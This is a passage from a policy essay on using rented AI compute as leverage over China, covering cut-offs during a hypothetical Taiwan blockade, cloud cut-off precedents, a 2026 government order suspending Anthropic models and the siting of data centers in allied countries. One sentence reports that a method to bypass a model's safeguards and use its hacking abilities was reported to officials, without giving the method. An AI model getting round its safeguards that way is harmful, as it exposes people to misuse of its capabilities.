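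With the November rule, the United States has already used some of its leverage, at least for rentals abroad, without any announced concession in return. Because BIS judges applications case by case, the government could still offer licenses as a reward. But the hope of gaining access is probably a weaker incentive than the fear of losing chips that a company already depends on.

### China's counter-leverage

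China can interrupt trade too. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms on its restricted lists. China's Ministry of Commerce responded with broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in products such as strong magnets. Tan notes that China was also responding to American tariffs. The two governments then suspended their measures in a one-year truce, and BIS has since extended its suspension.

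According to Tan, China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, and American weapons makers need those magnets. If the United States cut off compute, China could retaliate by withholding them, which could hurt the United States much more than the lost rent. By Drezner's reasoning, such retaliation would narrow the gap between the two countries' losses, so the United States should expect minor concessions instead of moderate ones.

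The 2025 dispute shows that Beijing can answer a threat with one of its own, and that Washington will make concessions to end that threat. This doesn't mean American leverage is worthless, since China made concessions too. A threat to cut off compute may be more useful for deterring China from stopping magnet exports than for winning anything new.

Compute is a better weapon than magnets in that the target can't stockpile it. The United States can stockpile magnets during a truce and pay for new factories elsewhere, but a rented chip-hour is lost if the customer doesn't use it. A renter can prepare only by training models early and copying out the weights, or by buying its own chips. Over several years, both countries will probably reduce their exposure, and it is not obvious which will do so faster.

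### Companies that need the income

Hirschman saw that trade creates businesses in the weaker country that want the trade to continue. Renting out chips also creates such businesses on the provider's side. A data center operator that borrowed money to buy chips for a Chinese customer has a strong interest in keeping that customer, and it can lobby its own government to let the rentals continue.

Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia's Jensen Huang personally lobbied President Trump before the government allowed H20 sales to China again, warning that the ban would cost the company $5.5 billion. When a government gives way to such pressure, China can expect American companies to argue against the next threat as well.

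The government can reduce this problem by limiting how much any operator depends on Chinese customers. Nvidia's reported quota for non-Chinese business does this to some extent, but an operator that earned 49% of its income from Chinese companies would still have a strong reason to keep them. Requiring operators to have other customers waiting for the same chips would help more, because an operator that can refill its data center within a month has much less reason to object to a cut-off. This requirement would cost little while demand is high.

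### A rival that sees the danger

Governments try to escape dependence on a rival. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure of international trade and planned to use it against its enemies. Farrell and Newman recount that Germany responded to Britain's hold on undersea cables by developing wireless technology. Hirschman later revised his own theory in *Beyond asymmetry* (published online in 2009), arguing that a dependent country thinks hard about loosening the tie, while the dominant country is usually busy with matters it considers more important.

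Beijing's order that data centers buy mostly Chinese chips is already a hedge, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect the domestic share to rise much higher. In the fall of 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That would not have been hard, since Beijing was keeping most of Nvidia's chips out.

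Brookings compares this policy to China's treatment of foreign payment cards. Chinese authorities kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years so that the Chinese network UnionPay could develop, even though merchants got worse service. Mastercard received a license only in 2020 and processed its first domestic transaction in 2024. A government that will accept such a loss for decades will also accept somewhat weaker AI models for a few years, which lowers L for Beijing even if L stays high for the companies.

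Hedging is expensive, however, and Chinese companies don't want to do all of it. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and AI, and Brookings notes that they would rather not depend on it for chips. Beijing's reported orders also concern chips inside China. It required companies to keep most of their H200 allowances outside the mainland, where Washington can more easily interfere with them. So far Beijing has protected its chipmakers more consistently than it has limited its companies' exposure to a cut-off.

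A more careful Chinese government would probably limit that exposure instead of ending it. If it wanted no more than 15% of the country's compute to be rented, companies that owned 1.7 million H100-equivalents could rent another 300,000. A cut-off would still hurt, but on Somala and Bye's figures, Huawei could replace the lost compute in well under a year. Washington might use the threat of a cut-off to win a minor concession in a trade dispute, but it could not expect to change Beijing's mind about Taiwan, because Beijing would have set the limit with that threat in mind.

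Hedging therefore limits the provider's leverage without removing it, and how much that limit matters depends on the alternative to renting. Renting is still better than selling the same chips, since a buyer can hedge just as easily and has less to lose in the first two years. The case for renting over refusing to do either is much weaker, because China controls how much leverage the provider has by choosing how much to rent, and it gets the full benefit of every chip-hour until the provider acts.

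## Cutting off access in a crisis

Suppose that in 2027 China's navy and coast guard start turning back ships bound for Taiwan. Chinese companies still rent about a million H100-equivalents outside China, because BIS has approved most license applications under the November 2026 rule. The US president threatens to end the rentals unless China lets the ships through, and ends them when China refuses. A blockade is a good test of whether renting gives the US leverage, because it could last for months and China could lift it at any time. If BIS refuses most licenses instead, the US will have fewer rentals to cut off.

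### Who would have to act

An operator can shut out a customer in minutes by canceling its logins and stopping its jobs. Getting every operator to do so would take longer.

| Where the Chinese company rents | What Washington could use | Whose cooperation it would need |
|---|---|---|
| American operator in Virginia | Sanctions | The operator's |
| American operator in Malaysia | Sanctions, or withdrawal of a license | The operator's, and possibly that of Malaysian courts |
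| Malaysian or Japanese operator | Withdrawal of a license, threats of punishment | The operator's, and probably the host government's |
| Chinese operator in China | Nothing immediate | Beijing's |

BIS's rule doesn't apply to rentals in Virginia, but sanctions could. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Christakis notes in *The Anthropic episode* that the threat must come at least in large part from outside the United States, a condition that a Chinese blockade would easily meet. The sanctions on Russia are a precedent. According to a Federal Register notice, they cover listed services supplied from the United States or by "a United States person, wherever located". In June 2024 the Treasury added some cloud services to the list.

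Similar wording for China would cover a cluster in Virginia and could cover Oracle's in Johor. But US sanctions often don't bind an American company's separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries, so they might not apply to the Johor cluster if Oracle ran it through a Malaysian company.

BIS can also act quickly by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it now needs a license for certain transactions. The government banned H20 sales this way in April 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters usually concern specific customers and often precede a public rule.

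Foreign operators would be harder to compel. In June 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported BIS guidance that "bona fide" data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing their advanced chips "until further notice". That last phrase suggests that BIS might one day tell them to stop, but it could not enforce such an order in Malaysia by itself. BIS usually threatens to withhold new chips, but that threat would be much weaker during a blockade of Taiwan, because most new AI chips come from there and few could leave. Washington would instead have to threaten an operator's access to dollars or persuade the host government. Japan would probably help, since a blockade would endanger its own shipping. Malaysia might prefer to stay out of the dispute.

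A determined president could probably make American operators stop the rentals within a day or two. Oracle's cluster alone would make up more than 60% of the million H100-equivalents if it reached its projected size. Foreign operators might take weeks to comply, and some might never do so.

### What the renter would lose

Training runs would stop on the first day, but a company that kept recent checkpoints outside the data center would lose little work. Developers regularly save these checkpoints, which are files from which they can resume training after a fault. Suppose a company has spent 60 days and about $11 million training a model like Kimi K3 on 2,500 Blackwell chips. It would lose a day's work if yesterday's checkpoint was already in China, but all 60 days if its only checkpoints were in the data center.

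Daily copies are practical even for a model that large. With a common training method, a checkpoint takes up about 12 bytes per weight, so K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need about 34 terabytes. Sending that over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes seven and a half hours. The company would still need another cluster to finish the run, and it would have to adapt its software if that cluster used Huawei chips.

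Services would suffer more on the first day. A chatbot that answers Indonesian users from chips in Johor would go offline unless its owner had spare capacity elsewhere. Users in China might notice little, because the government has pushed companies to run domestic services on Chinese chips.

Whether customers lost their stored data would depend on how much warning they had. In 2024, Microsoft wrote to Russian customers that it would end some cloud products and that they would lose "any data stored in them", according to Data Center Dynamics. Beijing would know the date of its own blockade and could tell companies to copy everything home first. But operators would notice if many Chinese customers suddenly began sending out huge amounts of data, and Washington might guess the reason, so Beijing might have to let its companies lose some data to keep the blockade secret.

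In the first month, the renters would lose 730 million H100-hours. That is enough computing for about 65 final training runs the size of K3's, though most of it would have gone to experiments and services. Companies would move their most valuable work to the roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents they own.

Over a year, the main loss would be slower progress. China might need one to three years to replace a million H100-equivalents in peacetime, and probably longer during a blockade, because smugglers would have few new Nvidia chips to divert. Huawei could keep producing, since its chips come from mainland factories, but it would have more trouble importing memory. American companies would also run short of new chips, though they would start with a much larger stock.

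Throughout a cutoff, Chinese companies would keep their code and every finished model they had copied from the cloud. China's armed forces could continue running those models on chips in China.

### Deterring a blockade and ending one

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence (persuading an adversary not to start something) from what he called compellence (making it act, for example by undoing what it has done). Deterrence is usually easier. The adversary can comply by doing nothing, and can claim it never planned to act. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and the adversary has to back down visibly if it complies.

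Before the blockade, the threat to end rentals would be a deterrent. Beijing would weigh the loss of a third of its compute alongside much larger dangers, such as a collapse in trade and a war with the United States. In ChinaTalk's August 2025 discussion, host Jordan Schneider guessed that China's position in AI hardware would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind, behind questions such as whether the army would perform as intended and whether the United States would fight. Lennart Heim thought access to chips might matter "on the margin".

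The threat would be more likely to deter a smaller action. If Beijing were considering a week of customs inspections to intimidate Taiwan, it would have less to gain, and losing its rented compute might outweigh that gain. But Beijing would have to know about the threat in advance. The November rule makes no demand of China, so at present it doesn't deter any particular action.

Once the blockade had begun, the cut-off would have to force Beijing to lift it. It suits this purpose in one way, because the renters' losses would continue each day until Beijing gave in, and operators could then restore access quickly. But China's leaders would have expected sanctions when they ordered the blockade. Lifting it would mean a public defeat over Taiwan, which they would be very unlikely to accept to restore ByteDance's access to rented servers.

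Holding chips in reserve to keep the offer to restore access believable would be expensive. At the price Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, leaving a million H100-equivalents idle would mean losing about $530 million a month in rent, and the shortage of new chips would probably push rents higher.

It is easier to imagine a limited exchange in which Washington restores some civilian services if China lets ships with fuel and medicine through. Beijing would probably ask for more and stop exporting rare-earth magnets in the meantime. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the United States announced the November rule. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, calls the two countries' trade truce "fragile" and notes that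 President Trump left the day the rule came out for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. If a licensing rule can endanger a truce in peacetime, compute would be only one item in any settlement over Taiwan.

### Whether a cut-off would prevent a war or hasten one

Ending rentals could give a president an option between a protest and a naval confrontation, one that kills nobody and that operators can reverse. Heim made a version of this case in the ChinaTalk discussion when he said that renting leaves the United States with more control if China should "go rogue". But Beijing might take a response that risks so little as a sign that Washington would risk nothing more. That is a good reason not to rely on a cut-off alone, but a weaker reason to leave the rentals running, since continuing to supply compute during a blockade would hardly look more resolute.

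A cut-off might also be too slow to matter. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, whereas losing compute would mainly delay Chinese models that were months from completion. China's forces would fight with software they already had. This objection holds for a short war, but a government can't be sure that a war it starts will be short, and a blockade is the kind of attack most likely to drag on. The prospect of later losses may therefore still deter an attack.

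Others fear that losing access to chips could make China more willing to fight. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that selling China chips made by TSMC reduces the risk of an invasion, because China then depends on Taiwan's factories. Schneider finds it bizarre to think that a Chinese leader would start a world war over missing out on AI. He expects Chinese companies to work around the restrictions, as DeepSeek's engineers did. The historian Chris Miller added that most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan go into phones and computers. China's own leading chipmaker was still using its best production lines for phones, which suggested that Xi did not see AI as a race that would decide the future. That evidence is from 2025, and Chinese leaders may value AI more now.

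Thompson's argument applies more to denying chips permanently than to threatening a cut-off. Beijing has a reason to hold back if it will lose its rented compute only by blockading Taiwan, but not if it expects to lose the compute anyway. Schneider points out that denial could instead make war less likely, if a large American lead in military AI convinced Beijing that it would lose.

Data centers could become targets too. China has a reason to protect a cluster in Johor while Chinese companies depend on it, but after a cut-off the chips might serve American customers, and China would lose no computing power by destroying them. Data centers in the Gulf have already come under attack. But a missile strike on Malaysia or Japan could bring another country into the war, and destroying a million H100-equivalents would remove only about 5% of the world's supply. Cyberattacks or sabotage are more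 likely, because Beijing could deny responsibility and might get help from former customers who knew the site's network.

### Slow and sudden cut-offs since 2022

No provider has publicly cut off a rival's AI compute during a military crisis. The closest cases involve finished AI models and ordinary cloud services such as email and business software.

Russia had two years to prepare for losing access to Western cloud software. Soon after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft suspended new sales there and Amazon's cloud service stopped accepting new customers from Russia and Belarus, but existing customers could mostly stay. In December 2023 the European Union banned companies from supplying certain management and design software to Russian businesses, including over the cloud, with a deadline of March 20, 2024. The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud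 services* reports that Microsoft warned customers and discussed a short delay, which gave them time to collect their data. Microsoft then began disconnecting products in stages, according to The Moscow Times (2024). The United States announced its own ban on June 12, 2024, and gave companies three months, until September 12, according to Miller & Chevalier.

Even with so much notice, many Russian organizations were unprepared. Up to 90% of corporate and state customers had used Microsoft products, and large banks asked the government to let them delay replacing foreign software until 2027. Some agencies and companies reportedly bought banned technology through intermediaries abroad. Oracle had left more abruptly, which led to lawsuits over prepaid licenses. Amazon's departure probably mattered less, because its largest customers in Russia were foreign companies, according to S&P Global.

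The cut-offs didn't end the war, but they are weak evidence about leverage because the cloud companies were obeying sanctions or leaving the market, and weren't offering to return if Russia withdrew. The case does suggest that customers may stay dependent on a provider long after a warning.

Microsoft acted much faster against Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49%. The EU imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025, and within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and cloud services. Nayara complained in a statement that it could not reach its own data despite "fully paid-up licences" (PTI, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider, and sued Microsoft. By July 30 Microsoft had restored the services, and Nayara withdrew its case (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy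 withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*).

Microsoft, an American company, had cut off Nayara, an Indian one, because of European law. Nayara argued that Indian law and their contract gave Microsoft no right to do this, but the court never ruled on the question. Microsoft said only that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). It is therefore unclear whether the lawsuit led Microsoft to restore service. If Oracle cut off ByteDance in Johor, ByteDance could try a similar suit in Malaysia.

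The basic facts of the dispute over the International Criminal Court are contested. On February 6, 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected but said it had never stopped serving the court itself. In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told British members of Parliament that the court had made the decision. Microsoft later asked them to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

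Whoever disconnected Khan, the penalties give companies reason to be cautious. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article from the news site Justice Info, reports that Americans who provide services to someone under these sanctions risk up to 20 years in prison. It warns that companies may do more than the law requires to be safe. The sanctions, which covered eleven court officials by December 2025, slowed the prosecutor's office but did not stop its investigations.

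An operator may also cut off access without any government's order, so a provider state can't assume that it alone decides when a cut-off happens. Microsoft's president told employees that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense after reviewing allegations in *The Guardian* (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

### The order of June 12, 2026

In the fastest case, the AI company Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, said the company disagreed with the order but was complying. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans on short notice, so it disabled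 both models for everyone.

The government relaxed the order on June 26, letting certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The interruption lasted 19 days.

The danger that prompted the order is disputed. Christakis recounts press reports that Amazon had told officials about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic said the method was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. Some of the officials involved reportedly came to think that the document that raised the alarm was misleading. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P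 Global (2026)). The government can evidently act within hours, but it may not check its evidence well at that speed.

The order's legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied partly on its power over emerging technologies and partly on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. The department treated remote use of a model as a "release" of controlled technology, despite BIS's long-standing position that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

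If the department's theory holds, BIS might try to stop rentals in Virginia by letter as well. That would be harder to defend, because a customer who rents a chip receives only the results of its own work. BIS did not claim that power in the November rule.

A cut-off of rented chips could also be more precise. An operator with a few large tenants knows which racks each one rents, whereas Anthropic had to sort through a huge number of users. The operator could disconnect ByteDance without affecting anyone else, as long as no other customer was a front for ByteDance.

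### Allies look for other clouds

The June order alarmed Europeans more than any cut-off of Russian companies had, although it was not aimed at Europe. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for European AI from politicians as different as France's Gabriel Attal and the Netherlands' Geert Wilders. A European Commission spokesperson said the episode further illustrated why Europe needed more technological independence, according to The Decoder. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) warned that cutting off foreigners was becoming normal. It called for enough computing power to develop European models, and for safeguards against American companies taking all of it.

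Christakis disputes the popular description of the order as a "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost access to the models too, and officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily for everyone. He thinks the government singled out foreigners because export law gave it no clear power over Americans. His account of the motive is convincing, but a European hospital or bank would lose the service whatever the motive was. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real.

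In October 2025, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative from a German state-owned company. But it was still using other Microsoft services months later, and it depends on American companies to store and analyze evidence. Replacing AI compute would be much harder than replacing office software, and Tech Policy Press questions whether Europe can build at the necessary speed and scale.

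American operators have responded with promises. In *Oral evidence* (2026) to Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, Milward said Microsoft would defend government customers in US courts, had written commitments to support customers into its contracts, and was creating a new governance structure in the EU that Britain could join. Microsoft also offers Azure Local, a version of its cloud that can run some kinds of work for a time without a connection to the company. Charlie Maynard, a member of Parliament, was not reassured, saying the US government has "a much bigger stick" than anyone else.

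Maynard has a point about the legal promises. Anthropic objected to the June order but obeyed it the same day, and a court victory weeks later would not have kept the models running that evening. Software that runs offline is better protection, but only for work that doesn't need a remote cluster or the newest model. Putting an American company's data center in Britain helps less than it seems, because the company would still have to obey American sanctions.

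A European operator that owned its chips would be much safer from a sudden cut-off. It would still need new chips from Nvidia, so Washington could hold it back over several years by restricting supply. The same independence would make it harder for Washington to cut off China. If Chinese companies rented chips from European clouds during a blockade of Taiwan, the United States would have to ask European governments to end the rentals, and those governments might want something in return.

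## Whether to build large AI data centers only in allied countries

The location of a data center determines whose police can enter it, whose courts can give orders to its staff, and which enemies can easily hit it. Laura Hiscott, who argued for renting out chips instead of exporting them, therefore wanted the chips kept in the United States or closely allied countries. The US government adopted a looser version of this idea in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 but abandoned it that May. In the same week, it endorsed plans for a huge AI campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which has no defense treaty with the United States. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain.

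### What counts as allied

A country could count as allied if it has a defense treaty with the United States or export controls similar to American ones. The US government could also disregard the country and consider only whether an American company operates the data center. The table shows how these tests apply to four countries.

| Country | Defense treaty with the United States? | On the AI Diffusion Rule's list of 18 allies and partners? | American operator? |
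|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Not in Tencent's rental from Datasection |
| UAE | No | No | Yes at Amazon's sites, but an Emirati company leads the new campus |
| Malaysia | No | No | Yes at Oracle's cluster in Johor, but not at many others |
| Singapore | No | No | Not at Megaspeed |

A defense treaty is a poor guide to how a country handles chips. Thailand and Brazil have defense treaties with the United States, yet both are among the five countries for which the November 2026 rule requires licenses because of the risk of diversion. Singapore, also one of the five, has no such treaty, but its officials joined the American inspection of Megaspeed in 2025.

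The Diffusion Rule chose its trusted countries mainly by their export controls. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the government chose 18 places it thought had effective measures against diversion. They included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has had no defense treaty with the United States since 1980. The list left out Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, though all are in NATO. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* infers that even a dependable ally could fail to qualify if Washington doubted its capacity to enforce controls.

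Judging data centers by their operator can give different results for two buildings in the same city. An American company must obey US sanctions wherever it works, so the operator's nationality is a good test of whether Washington can order a shutdown. It is less useful for judging other dangers, because technicians in Johor must also obey the Malaysian police, and an American name on the building may attract an attack.

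### The Gulf agreements

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Two days later, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States.

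G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for access to Nvidia chips and other technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first phase is a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE.

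The chip counts below assume 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, including cooling.

| Part of the campus | Power | Blackwell chips | H100-equivalents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 megawatts | 100,000 | 250,000 | Construction finished |
| Stargate UAE, including those buildings | 1 gigawatt | 500,000 | 1.25 million | Partly built |
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | 2.5 million | 6.25 million | Mostly planned |

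At full size, the campus would have nearly a third as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. So far, G42's data center company has completed buildings for 4% of the planned power. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before customers use it.

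It is also unclear who will use the campus. Officials had said that OpenAI would be the first tenant and would eventually take 20% of the capacity, but it had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had leased a campus twice as large as the entire Emirati project, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI therefore still needs computing power, though price or timing, as well as the war, could explain why it hadn't signed the Emirati lease.

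Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, announced in 2025 that it wanted 1.9 gigawatts of data centers by 2030 and about 6 gigawatts by 2034. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, less than 4% of Humain's goal for 2030. For G42, the same number of chips would fill about a third of the first two buildings. By approving chips in batches, the US government can check how a host handles one delivery before allowing the next.

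### Police, courts and seizure

The US government has the most control over data centers on its own soil. A prosecutor can get a search warrant for a data center in Virginia, and federal agents can carry it out. In Japan, American investigators would need the Japanese authorities to conduct the search. A treaty on legal assistance makes this easier, but the request can still take months.

The Megaspeed inspection shows that a country without a defense treaty may cooperate too. It is less clear whether a host will act quickly against a company that brings it a lot of business. Malaysia might help the United States find smuggled chips but refuse to shut down a legal cluster that serves ByteDance.

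A host country that opposed a shutdown could try to block it in court. This works poorly if the operator controls the cluster from abroad, because engineers in Seattle can cancel a customer's logins before a judge in Kuala Lumpur hears the case. A court could still penalize the operator's local company or order it to restore the service, the remedy Nayara sought in India.

The host could also seize the building. The operator might delete the data and the encryption keys, but Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch. A host with electricity and good engineers could therefore install new software and use the chips. Russia did something similar with aircraft in 2022. When sanctions forced foreign leasing companies to end their contracts, Russia let its airlines keep more than 400 planes worth about $10 billion. The airlines kept many of them flying despite a ban on spare parts.

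A host that wants more chips has a strong reason not to seize the ones already in the country. At the price Indosat paid for its Blackwell chips, 100,000 of them would cost about $4.3 billion. If the UAE seized that many, it would risk not getting the chips for the other 96% of its campus. That deterrent will weaken as the campus fills up, though chips age quickly and the UAE would always need replacements.

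Allied governments also intervene in foreign companies. In 2025 the Netherlands temporarily took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. An ally is much less likely to seize an American data center, but it might well delay a shutdown that would harm its own hospitals or banks. In most host countries, secret cooperation with China is a more plausible danger than open seizure, because a government could allow it without giving up future deliveries.

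### Theft of model weights

American developers have their own reason to care about location, because serving a model from Abu Dhabi requires putting a copy of its weights there. The host country's intelligence service could pressure a local technician to copy the weights, or could tamper with the machines.

Each additional site that holds a copy of a model gives thieves another chance to steal it. If the chance of a successful theft were 1% a year at each site, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft across ten sites would be nearly 10% a year. The real risk is unknown, but a developer might for this reason want to keep its best model in a few buildings, even if it trusted every host.

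Building data centers in allied countries mainly reduces the danger from local staff, police and intelligence services. An ally might still want to study an American model for itself, but it would be less likely to pass the weights to China. An allied location helps less against hackers, who can attack a poorly protected server in Virginia over the internet from anywhere. A well-run site in the UAE could therefore be safer than a badly run one in Japan.

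### The Iranian attacks of 2026

On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Uptime Institute, this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

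| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1 | After a fire forces a power cut in the UAE, Amazon expects restoration to take at least a day |
| By March 3 | Amazon confirms the drone strikes and warns of a prolonged recovery |
| April | Iran's armed forces release a video that threatens Stargate UAE and includes a map of its location |
| September 15 | Amazon announces that it cannot restore data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones; its Bahrain region is still effectively offline |

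The first estimate, reported in Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, was therefore wrong by more than six months. The sites had structural damage, lost power, and suffered water damage from firefighting. Amazon has not announced a date for full restoration. It said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

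Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers kept separate so that the zones should not all fail at once. A customer can keep copies in two zones and switch if one fails. In the UAE, the attack disabled two of the three zones at the same time. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) concludes that standard backup arrangements failed because the damage hit several sites at once. These arrangements work well against a fire or a broken cable, but an attacker can choose to hit every zone.

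Large AI clusters would be harder to replace than ordinary cloud servers. A bank can move its records to Europe if Europe has some spare servers. A developer that loses 100,000 Blackwell chips will still have its model if it kept checkpoints elsewhere, but it may not find another 100,000 chips to rent.

### Whether alliance or distance mattered

Building only in treaty allies would have kept these data centers out of the UAE and Bahrain, but the lack of a treaty does not explain why Iran attacked them. According to The Straits Times, Iran fired at Gulf neighbors that hosted American forces. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) that the Guards also declared regional sites linked to 18 American technology companies legitimate targets.

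Close ties to the United States thus made the sites more attractive targets. They were also easier to hit because both countries are within about 250 kilometers of Iran's coast. Stargate UAE is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

A defense treaty can deter an attacker who fears bringing the United States into a war. It could hardly have deterred Iran, which the United States was already bombing. In a war over Taiwan, it would hardly deter China from attacking Japan if American forces were already fighting from bases there. Southern Japan is about 800 kilometers from Shanghai, while Johor, in neutral Malaysia, is more than twice as far from the nearest part of China and has no American base. Data centers may therefore be safer from Chinese missiles in Malaysia than in Japan.

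Seoul, the capital of another treaty ally, is only about 50 kilometers from North Korea. Taiwan was on the Diffusion Rule's list despite being the most likely place for a war between the United States and China. A planner who wants to reduce the risk of attack should therefore consider distance from likely enemies, nearby military targets and air defenses before treaties. The interior of the United States does well on all three, which supports building there more than it supports building in allied countries in general.

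The UAE has responded by redesigning its planned 5-gigawatt campus rather than abandoning it. Sources told Reuters that the campus, originally planned for one 10-square-mile site, would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. Planners were adding drone and missile interceptors. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not determine how the changes would affect the cost or schedule.

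Spreading the chips across several sites limits the damage from any one strike but makes it harder to train one model on all of them. Ten 500-megawatt sites would each hold about 250,000 Blackwells, still a hundred times as many as Kimi K3's final run probably used. If all the sites were in the UAE, they would also all be within range of Iranian strikes.

### The case for building elsewhere

CSIS argues that demand for computing power has grown too fast to keep all AI infrastructure in the United States, and that companies build where power is cheap and governments help them. The UAE has offered a great deal of power and money. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

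Other hosts have also built quickly. Malaysia had about 100 megawatts of data center capacity in 2023, and CSIS cites projections of roughly 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, a 35-fold increase in four years. In the UAE, the first two buildings of the campus were complete about 19 months after it was unveiled.

Even so, most of the world's capacity is already in countries that an allied-only policy would allow. CSIS cites data showing that more than half was in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in the United States and the 18 favored countries combined. OpenAI's 10-gigawatt lease also weakens the argument that the industry can't expand without the Gulf. Sites elsewhere can provide extra capacity sooner, but losing them would probably slow American companies rather than stop them.

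Supporters of the Emirati campus also say it would provide fast connections to nearly half the world's population. Speed matters for video calls and games but much less for chatbots. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometers from Virginia, so a signal in optical fiber needs at least 110 milliseconds for the round trip, while a model often takes several seconds to write an answer.

Some hosts might buy Chinese chips if the United States refused to supply them. CSIS expects countries outside the favored 18 to try to join that group, but says some might instead work together on a "Third Way", building systems good enough to make them less dependent on Washington. China could not soon replace American suppliers for the largest projects. Even if Huawei made 750,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, the high estimate, it would need more than eight years at that rate to fill the Emirati campus. An order for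 50,000 would take less than a month's output, but Huawei can't meet demand even in China. The United States is therefore more likely to lose hosts of small projects to China for now, but the risk for large projects will grow.

Building in fewer countries also concentrates other risks. A power failure, a new law or a labor dispute in one country would affect more of the world's AI services. Foreign customers would have more reason to worry that one government could cut them off. That worry is already driving some Europeans to look for their own clouds.

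### The AI Diffusion Rule's compromise

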